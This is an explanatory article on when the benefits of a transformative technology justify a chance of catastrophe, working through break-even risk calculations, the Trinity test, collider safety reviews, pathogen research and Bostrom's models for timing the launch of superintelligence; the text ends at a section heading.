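# When is a transformative technology worth a catastrophic risk? Arguments from the size of the stakes

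## What is an argument from the stakes?

An argument from the stakes is an argument for or against a technology that rests mainly on how large its possible benefits or harms are. People usually make such arguments about transformative technologies, which they expect to change living standards, lifespans or power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. When such a technology also carries some chance of disaster, both supporters and opponents can appeal to enormous stakes. The problem predates artificial intelligence (AI). *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that before the first atomic test in July 1945, three physicists had to check whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. The present dispute is mostly about AI, especially superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Supporters expect superintelligence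 to cure diseases and lengthen lives, while opponents fear that it will kill everyone.

In the simplest version of the choice, a team has built a machine that will make life much better for everybody if it works and kill everybody if it fails. The team can switch it on or take it apart, and its engineers put the chance of failure at 10%. Whether they should switch it on depends heavily on what "much better" means.

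### The break-even risk

The usual tool for such a choice is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Häggström gives the example of a new product with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, which on average kills 8,000. He gives that figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 brought this measure into risk analysis, and it is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines.

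Applied to the machine, the calculation takes three lines. Let V0 be the value of the baseline, which is whatever one assumes will happen if nobody builds the technology, or if somebody builds it later. For now the baseline is simply life as it is. Let V1 be the value of success, and let catastrophe be worth zero. If p is the probability of catastrophe, switching the machine on has an expected value of (1 − p) × V1, while taking it apart gives V0 for certain. Switching it on is therefore better when

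(1 − p) × V1 > V0, or in other words when p < 1 − V0/V1.

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which going ahead and holding back are equally good. If success is worth 1.1 times the status quo, the break-even risk is about 9%, so the team should take apart its machine, which has a 10% risk of catastrophe. If success is worth twice the status quo, the break-even risk is 50%. If it is worth 35 times the status quo, the break-even risk is about 97%, and the team should go ahead even with a machine that has a 96% chance of killing everyone.

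The break-even risk rose from 9% to 97% because the description of success changed, not because anyone learned more about the machine. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) arrives at the figure of 35 in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by comparing 1,400 years of remaining life with 40, though the forum version opens with his advice not to fixate on the specific numbers. Beyond 35, a bigger benefit hardly changes the break-even risk. Raising the value of success a further tenfold, to 350, increases it only from 97.1% to 99.7%.

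Opponents can do the same thing with the value of catastrophe. Setting it at zero fixes how much there is to lose, so it is cleaner to measure both outcomes from the baseline. Let G be what success adds to the baseline and L what catastrophe takes away. Going ahead then has the higher expected value when p is below G/(G + L). This gives the same answers as before, but it no longer matters where the zero of the scale lies. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, measures the value of humanity's future in a similar way, as the difference that immediate and painless extinction would make.

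In units of the status quo:

| What success adds (G) | What catastrophe takes away (L) | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 34 | 1 | 97% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 999 | 0.1% |

So a larger described benefit pushes the threshold towards 100%, and a larger described loss pushes it towards zero.

Most people also don't maximize expected value when their own lives are at stake. The 50% row is a coin flip between doubling one's remaining lifespan and dying immediately, and Bostrom himself remarks that few people would take it, perhaps not even with an extra $10,000 or an extra year of life added. Economists call this risk aversion, which means preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one with the same or a somewhat higher expected amount of the good at stake. A risk-averse team would accept only risks well below the thresholds in the table.

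### What there is to lose

The size of L depends first on the kind of disaster. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm to a large part of humanity. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom places risks on two scales, scope (from one person to nearly all future generations) and severity (from imperceptible to crushing). Existential risks are at the far end of both scales.

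He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why the far end might deserve its own name. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. He believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much bigger, because the survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years.

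Extinction is the clearest example of a catastrophe, but Greaves lists others that seem similarly bad, including a nuclear war whose survivors never get beyond subsistence and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Such outcomes can have negative value in the break-even formula. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter complained that Bostrom had compared only ordinary life, long life and death, and had left out a future in which a few people control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude they can't escape. If such a future is a real possibility, L is larger than the value of the lives at risk.

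Whether Parfit was right about the last 1% depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, only the welfare of people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, counts. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who might come to exist counts as well. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, by Thornley, describes person-affecting views as implying that, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the underlying intuition that an act can be wrong only if it makes things worse for some existing or future person. People who never exist can't be worse off, so a person-affecting view leaves most of the billion years of lost history out of L, though it still counts the eight billion deaths in full.

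### Four forms of the argument

In practice people argue from the stakes in four ways, two of which are easy to run together.

- The benefit is immense. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a century of scientific progress within a decade, in the summary that Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, gives of his vision.
- Delay costs lives. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, Bostrom points out, and superintelligence might save many of them if it came in time.
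- The harm is immense. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, reject the comparison with a new drug and its side effects, on the ground that "extinction is forever" and the risk is global.
- Other dangers are worse. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as Häggström reports him, accepts some risk from AI because so much else threatens to wipe us out and AI might save us from it.

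The claim of an immense benefit raises G, and the claim of an immense harm raises L. The appeals to delay and to other dangers lower the value of the status quo, which raises G and reduces L. Suppose success is worth 2, the status quo 1 and catastrophe 0, so that the break-even risk is 50%. Convincing the audience that the status quo is worth only 0.5 raises the break-even risk to 75%, without any claim about the technology.

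The appeals to delay and to other dangers need different evidence, though. The appeal to delay counts the lives or welfare lost for each year the technology is late, which one can estimate from mortality tables and a guess about what the technology would cure. The appeal to other dangers compares transition risk, the one-off chance of catastrophe from introducing the technology, with background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from everything else. It works only if the technology reduces background risk, because otherwise humanity faces both risks.

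### The choices that decide the result

Each of these arguments has a stakes framing, a choice about which benefits, harms and alternatives to weigh and how to describe them. Four of these choices affect the conclusion most.

The argument depends partly on the baseline, which is what happens without the technology. Critics of AI development often compare it to Russian roulette, while Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The immediate risk of death could be the same in both cases, but the roulette player would otherwise have been fine and the patient would not. Bostrom is surely right that a world in which everyone ages and dies is not a safe baseline, but that baseline can change. Another commenter in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked why medical progress without superintelligence, the obvious other way to save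 those 170,000 people a day, appears only as a side calculation. Bostrom does say that an effective anti-ageing therapy could postpone the best launch date considerably. In the formula, a better baseline lowers the break-even risk, but by less when the claimed benefit is larger. If success is worth 2 and ordinary medicine raises the baseline from 1 to 1.5, the break-even risk falls from 50% to 25%. If success is worth 35, even doubling the baseline only lowers it from 97% to 94%.

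The size of the stakes also depends on who counts. In his 2013 article, Bostrom takes the impersonal view and concludes that preventing existential catastrophe should dominate other aims. In his 2026 paper, he takes the person-affecting view, leaves the impersonal analysis for future work, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Häggström's one-in-a-million product kills 8,000 people on average if only the living count, but ten billion if we add the 10 million billion people who, on a conservative estimate, might live on this planet in the future.

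One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the choice of ethical framework "trivially overdetermines the answer". Replying to a different commenter in the same discussion, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it may be one component of a more complicated morality and is therefore worth investigating. That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but the objection is right that the choice of framework settles the result of the calculation, and this is equally true of the 2013 article. Neither calculation captures a middle position, in which people now alive care about future generations, as Häggström points out he does. If many people do, then human extinction frustrates something that existing people want, as well as killing them, and L grows even on a view that counts nobody else.

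The break-even formula compares going ahead now with never going ahead, so it can't settle whether to wait. Suppose success is worth 35, the risk today is 20%, and some years of safety work would bring it down to 10%. Both risks are far below 97%, so going ahead is better than never doing so in either case. But going ahead now is worth 0.8 × 35 = 28, and going ahead later is worth 0.9 × 35 = 31.5, minus any value lost through the delay. Waiting is better unless that loss exceeds 3.5, which is three and a half times the value of the status quo. A risk below the break-even level is therefore a reason not to give up the technology for ever, but not enough reason to build it this year. Bostrom uses "launch now or never" only as his opening model and spends most of the paper on timing.

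How much is lost by waiting depends in turn on who counts. If only people now alive count, everyone who dies during the wait misses the entire benefit, and waiting becomes the worse choice once roughly a ninth of the people now alive have died. If people born during the wait count equally, they receive the benefit in place of those who died, and most of the loss disappears.

Last, the argument needs a value for p. Decision theorists speak of decisions "under risk" when the probabilities are known and "under uncertainty" when they are not. Hansson (2004) observes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones with fair dice and coins. Elsewhere, people choose to treat the probabilities as known to simplify the problem. Häggström writes that no reliable estimate exists of the chance that releasing a new AI model will cause a catastrophe.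 Not knowing the chance does not make it small. In an example from Bostrom's 2013 article, even an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

How much this ignorance matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the engineers admit that their 10% estimate could be anything from 2% to 40%. If the break-even risk is 97%, the machine is worth the risk even at 40%, and if it is 0.1%, the machine isn't worth the risk even at 2%. Finding out how dangerous the machine is becomes important only when the stakes on the two sides are roughly comparable.

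## How did scientists weigh catastrophic risks before AI?

### The Trinity test

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work, and one of them, Edward Teller, asked what it would do to the air. Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. A bomb hot enough to fuse some of them might therefore start a reaction that heated the next layer of air, and so on around the planet. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, recalled in a 1991 interview that he had worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Meanwhile, Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be director of the laboratory, had gone to see his superior, Arthur Compton. The two men concluded that they needed further experiments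 to be sure, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a classified report in 1946, a year after the test. A nitrogen fire can spread only if fusion produces energy faster than the hot air loses it. Each fusion can give fast helium nuclei up to 17.7 million electronvolts, millions of times the energy released by burning a molecule of fuel. The helium nuclei pass some of this energy to the nuclei around them, which feeds the fire, and some to electrons. The hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away because air is transparent to them.

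Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in their most pessimistic version, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees. No bomb then planned could heat the air to that temperature.

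They ended less firmly. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they allowed a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. That work came in the early 1950s, when the United States had already been exploding nuclear bombs for years. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions and found fusion less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

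Wiescher and Langanke argue that nobody could call ignition impossible in July 1945, because the reaction rates had not been measured. Bethe later insisted that it was "simply impossible" and not a matter of probabilities, although Time magazine reported him telling a Senate committee only that it "seems extremely unlikely". The missing measurements probably matter less than Wiescher and Langanke suggest, because the physicists had already assumed a very pessimistic reaction rate. The remaining doubt was whether they had overlooked some other way for the fire to spread, which is hard to quantify.

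One number survives from the affair, but it is probably worthless as a measurement. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. In Kent's account of it, Compton said he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, a ninth as large. Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was much too large. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* raises doubts about the interview, since many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent answers that Compton never corrected the story, as he surely would have if it had misrepresented him. Compton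 may well have said it, but the number can't have come from the calculation, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared rates of energy and never produced a probability.

The figure is more interesting as a measure of the risk Compton would accept. If his break-even risk was three in a million, he would have been treating the loss from the end of humanity (L) as about 330,000 times as large as the gain from having the bomb (G). With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, he would also have been accepting about 7,000 deaths on average.

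The expected benefit of building the bomb changed during the project. At first it was beating Germany to the bomb, and Nautilus reports that Compton and Oppenheimer decided to press ahead for that reason while they tried to quantify the danger. But Germany surrendered in May 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) explains the remaining reasons for a test in July. The laboratory had a uranium bomb reliable enough to use without a full test, but too little enriched uranium to make many. It could make more plutonium bombs, but their design was too complicated to trust untested. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, also wanted President Truman to know whether he had a working weapon before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam. These were serious reasons during a war with Japan, but if the acceptable risk had depended on the threat of a Nazi bomb, it should have fallen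 when Germany surrendered.

Scientists and officers inside a secret project made the decision, and the public heard little of the question before Buck's article. The same people had much better procedures for fallout, a more ordinary danger. The project's doctors set a radiation level at which they would evacuate nearby towns, and 144 soldiers stood ready to do it. When a storm threatened to wash fallout onto the surrounding country, the project's leaders moved the test from 4:00 to 5:30 in the morning, although the delay made it harder to keep secret. Nobody set a comparable threshold for the risk of ending the world, unless Compton's figure counts as one.

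### Particle colliders

In 1999 newspapers and magazines reported fears that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth. RHIC smashes gold nuclei together at very high energies. Physicists looked most closely at a scenario involving strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the usual kinds. If strange matter were stable, some strangelets had a negative charge, and RHIC could make one of these that survived long enough to slow down, it would attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet. Theorists had arguments against the first steps in this chain that most physicists found convincing.

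Two groups went further and looked for evidence in nature, Busza and colleagues in a review for Brookhaven, and Dar and colleagues, whose work also covered a planned experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Hut and Rees had already used this fact in 1983 against a different fear, that a collider might tip empty space into a lower-energy state and destroy all stable matter. For strangelets, Busza and colleagues argued that cosmic rays would have destroyed the Moon long ago if such collisions were dangerous, and Dar and colleagues argued that astronomers would see far more exploding stars. (The Earth's own survival is weaker evidence, since nobody would be here to report the alternative.)

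Both groups used these observations to set upper bounds on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years, and they described the bounds in very reassuring terms. Dar and colleagues bounded the chance of a quick catastrophe at 2 in 100 million and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. As Kent points out, that doesn't follow. Five hundred million years is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 2 in 100 million per run, the expected number of times the Earth would be destroyed is one.

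Busza and colleagues made a similar slip. In the first version of their review, one set of assumptions gave a bound of about 1 in 10,000, which they wrote left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed at how this happened. On those assumptions, the Moon's history is equivalent to about 10,000 runs of RHIC. If a run were nearly certain to produce a disaster, the Moon's chance of surviving would be about e^−10,000, which is practically zero, so its survival seems to show that RHIC is safe. But if a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the expected number of disasters on the Moon would be one, and its chance of surviving would be e^−1, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a large risk but leaves a risk of 1 in 10,000 quite possible.

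Kent tested each bound by multiplying it by the six billion people then alive. The table uses the bounds from the revised review, in which Busza and colleagues refined their calculation.

| Upper bound on the risk over ten years | Whose bound | Expected deaths if the risk were that high |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 billion | Busza and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 0.12 |
| 1 in 50 million | Dar and colleagues, main bound | 120 |
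| 1 in 500,000 | Busza and colleagues, middle assumptions | 12,000 |
| 1 in 500,000 | Dar and colleagues, slow destruction | 12,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Busza and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 60,000 |

These figures are upper bounds, and Kent says repeatedly that the true risk may well have been zero. But he argues that if somebody offers a bound as sufficient reassurance, we should ask whether we would go ahead knowing that the risk was exactly that high. Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent replied that, by the standard principle of risk aversion, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain, unless one is willing to say that each death matters less when many people die together.

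One objection is that Kent counted the risks of RHIC and ignored its benefits. He agreed that basic physics is worth something, and that a small chance of a discovery that saved many lives could in principle offset a small chance of catastrophe. But he thought the comparison with certain deaths already took the benefits into account. If RHIC were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public, through a radiation leak for instance, no government would allow it, whatever it might teach us about physics. So a risk at the level of the main bound was too high even with the benefits included. He added that benefits can justify a risk but can't make it negligible, and people had told the public that the risk was negligible.

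Kent is persuasive about RHIC, whose main product was knowledge. But if someone expects a technology to save lives on a very large scale, his test can allow a risk far above the one he rejected. Most governments, for example, would approve a vaccine that was certain to kill 120 people if it saved a hundred thousand. Kent also looked for a limit that depends less on such comparisons, using British rules for radioactive waste. Under those rules, a risk of killing about five people is unacceptable if it is above one in a million per year. Scaled up to the world's population, that gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 a year, or 1 in 10^22 if future lives count equally.

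After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassuring descriptions of the bounds, said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable, and relied on the theoretical arguments. Kent thought this was a good scientific response but was unhappy about the politics. As he understood it, the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no effort by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still linked to the uncorrected text.

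CERN went through a similar process before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008. Its reviewers again relied on cosmic rays, but whatever a cosmic ray produces flies on at nearly the speed of light, while a collider might produce something slow enough to stay inside the Earth. For microscopic black holes, the physicists Giddings and Mangano addressed this problem in 2008 by pointing to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones and have survived. CERN commissioned the review and accepted it. Both machines then ran for years without harm, which is good evidence against a large risk but almost none against a risk of 1 in 50 million.

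### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

Suppose physicists show that the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion. That figure assumes that their argument is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper that used the LHC as its main example, pointed out that people who act on such a figure also need to allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake. The full probability of catastrophe is

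P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose one safety argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that when the argument is flawed the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe occurs is then 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. These inputs are only illustrative.

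| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10^15 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 billion |

In the second row, the physicists' estimate is a million times smaller than in the first, but with eight billion people alive, expected deaths stay at about 800. The third row shows the effect of adding a second, fully independent safety argument that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Such independence is hard to achieve. Kent warned that the cosmic-ray bounds for RHIC themselves depended on theoretical assumptions, so a mistake in the theory could undermine both safety arguments.

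The weak point of this reasoning is the third column. A mistake in a safety argument means only that the argument no longer rules disaster out, not that disaster is likely. Somebody who thinks the risk would still be one in a billion without the argument adds only one in a trillion to their estimate, which can be ignored. Ord and his colleagues therefore show that a figure like 1 in 10^15 can't be the whole risk unless we also have good reason to think disaster unlikely without the calculation behind it. They don't show that colliders were dangerous.

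Both earlier cases included errors. Bethe recalled that in 1942 the Berkeley physicists thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen that they hoped to use in a fusion bomb. It turned out to be very difficult. They were right about nitrogen that year but wrong about this closely related reaction, luckily in the harmless direction. The first version of the RHIC review also contained a mistake about risk that an outside reader could find. Two examples are too few to establish an error rate, but they make one flaw in a thousand look optimistic.

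### Research on more transmissible viruses

Unlike nitrogen fusion and strangelets, laboratory viruses have hurt people, so those who argued about the risk had some accident records to work with. Their estimates still differed by a factor of millions.

News emerged in 2011 that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made forms of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Supporters expected the work to help with vaccines and to show which mutations to watch for in wild viruses. Critics feared that an infected worker would carry such a virus out of the laboratory and start a pandemic.

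In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby used records of infections in high-containment laboratories to estimate the risk of a pandemic. They multiplied the infection rate by the chance that one infected worker would set off a pandemic, which gave a probability of 0.01% to 0.1% for each year of work in one laboratory. They then multiplied this by the number of people such a pandemic might kill and got between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier replied that average records were weak evidence of the risk in his own laboratory, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff and plans to isolate anyone exposed. Allowing for these precautions, he expected an accident of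 this kind less than once in 33 billion years.

Fouchier was right that general accident rates may overstate the risk in an unusually careful laboratory. But the model-error argument makes a figure as low as his, about 3 in 100 billion a year, hard to believe. He got it by multiplying several small probabilities, which is valid only if the precautions don't tend to fail together. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this reasoning is wrong, and in that case the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby is right, the risk becomes about 1 in 10 million a year. That is over 3,000 times his estimate but still a thousand times below theirs, so the argument doesn't establish their figure either.

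The US government, which paid for much of this research, changed its policy several times. In October 2014 it paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after which a federal panel reviewed proposals one at a time. Reviewers had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. If safer experiments would yield most of the same knowledge, the benefit of the risky one is only the extra knowledge it would add. In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy that was to start a year later. In May 2025, just before it was due to start, President Trump ordered a stop to federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and told officials to write a replacement policy. None of these policies set a numerical limit on the risk.

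### Faster science against new biological dangers

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) widened the question from a few flu experiments to science as a whole. Clancy, then a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science if faster science also gives more people the means to engineer deadly viruses. In his model, the yearly risk from such viruses jumps at some future date, and faster science brings that date forward. He compares faster science with science at its usual pace, so nobody in the model has to give up research.

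He weighed this against the benefits of higher incomes and better health. On his preferred assumptions, a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. If the new dangers can kill many people but can't end civilization, they would have to kill about an extra 0.15% of the population every year, or some 12 million people in a world of eight billion, before faster science did more harm than good.

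Clancy used forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate the size of the danger. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-term forecasting contests, and the rest were mostly specialists in the relevant risks. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, then debated in mixed groups and revised them. The two groups' median forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years still differed widely.

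| Kind of pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Genetically engineered | Domain experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Domain experts | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

When Clancy converted the tournament's forecasts into yearly risks, the experts' figure for deaths was 20 times the superforecasters'. Both figures are well below 0.15% a year, so for this part of the problem the benefits of science outweigh the risk whichever group is right.

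The experts' estimate of the risk of human extinction was 140 times the superforecasters', and this disagreement can change whether faster science is worth the risk. In one version of the model, if the experts are right, faster science is a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present-day welfare. If the superforecasters are right, that threshold rises to around 14,000 years, assuming it scales in simple proportion to the forecast. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present-day welfare should therefore oppose faster science if the experts are right and support it if the superforecasters are.

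Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, although he accepts that their forecasts may be wrong. They have a real track record, but it comes from questions that resolved within a few years, and nobody has one for forecasting extinction.

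## How much risk could longer lives for people now alive justify?

Clancy's result depended on how much one values humanity's future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom leaves that out by counting only people alive today. He asks which launch date would be best for them, given that superintelligence might kill them all or might let them live for centuries.

Bostrom is answering people who think the risk of extinction is reason enough not to build superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think it would almost certainly kill everyone, call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others would stop development over a 1-in-10 chance of extinction. Bostrom replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it, though later.

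This is why Bostrom compares developing the technology to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient's chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much he cares about distant years, how much better he would feel afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. Bostrom's models include a term for each of these factors.

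The disease in this comparison is ordinary death, and 170,000 people die each day. That is about 62 million a year, or nearly 0.8% of eight billion people. If superintelligence would have saved all 62 million, a year's delay would lose about as many lives, on average, as an extra 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. So on a simple headcount of people now alive, a year of safety work is worth the delay if it lowers extinction risk by more than 0.8 percentage points.

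### Forty years against 1,400

The first model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, people alive today would live about 40 more years on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. He assumes superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

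If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk is 33%. Better lives raise both figures. They become 98.6% and 66.7% if a year after the launch is worth two of today's years, and 99.7% and 93.3% if it is worth ten.

In these models, "catastrophe" means extinction. Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could be higher still, perhaps even 100%, because such a system might not kill everyone. This argument holds only if the survivors' lives are worth living.

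### Waiting for a safer system

The next model lets people wait while researchers make the system safer. Before the launch, everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year (one in 40), and after a successful launch this drops to one in 1,400. Safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion every year. If p(t) is the risk that remains after t years, then launching at that point gives an expected number of further years of

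40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400.

The first term is the number of years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk, and safety work removes a tenth of it every year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by two percentage points. But it also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, which matters only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is also two percentage points. The gain and loss nearly cancel, and the exact optimum is to wait eight months. If the risk is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five points, against an expected loss of only 1.25, so the best wait is longer, at 9.4 years.

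In general, people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r),

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate of safety progress. (Strictly, r is the continuous rate, so a 10% yearly fall means r = 0.105.) The waits in the table are Bostrom's, and the second column comes from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 80% |
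|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is fast, people wait for a very low risk but reach it soon. If progress is slow, each year of waiting removes too little risk to justify the 2.5% chance of dying, so they launch at a risk of 50% or even 80%. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of progress, where safety work still reduces the risk each year but takes many years to finish. The exception is a risk above 97.1% that never falls, in which case they should never launch.

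### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom next adds discounting, which gives less weight to a year of life simply because it comes later. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, while the status quo of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the ratio between them from 35 to less than 2.

He then assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. Finally, he values x years (after discounting and adjusting for quality) at x to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics, so that extra years matter less to people who already expect many. Each row of the table below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it. The waits are again Bostrom's, and the last column follows from his formulas.

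| Model | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year | Break-even risk if safety never improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 8 months | 9.4 years | no wait | 97% |
| Discounting at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 44% |
| Life twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | no wait | 72% |
| Diminishing value of years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 61% |

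Discounting moves the launch later and more than halves the break-even risk. Bostrom concludes that discounting "rarely produces very long delays", but this seems inconsistent with his table for a 3% discount rate. In 12 of its 49 cells, people should wait at least 29 years or never launch. All 12 have a starting risk of 50% or more and safety progress of 1% a year or less, and Bostrom warns that some of his values may be unrealistically extreme.

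Better lives after the launch move the best launch date earlier again, but only up to a point. With discounting at 3% and risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after the launch would justify launching at once only if the risk were below 34%. Above that, safety work increases the chance of success faster than deaths and discounting reduce its value. If the gap in quality is large enough, discounting also favors an earlier launch instead of a later one, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

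The diminishing value of extra years delays the launch only moderately, because the risk aversion in the model is mild. Someone with these preferences would turn down a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying now, but would accept the bet if the chance of death were below 40%. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would launch when it had fallen to about 21%.

### A pause once the system exists

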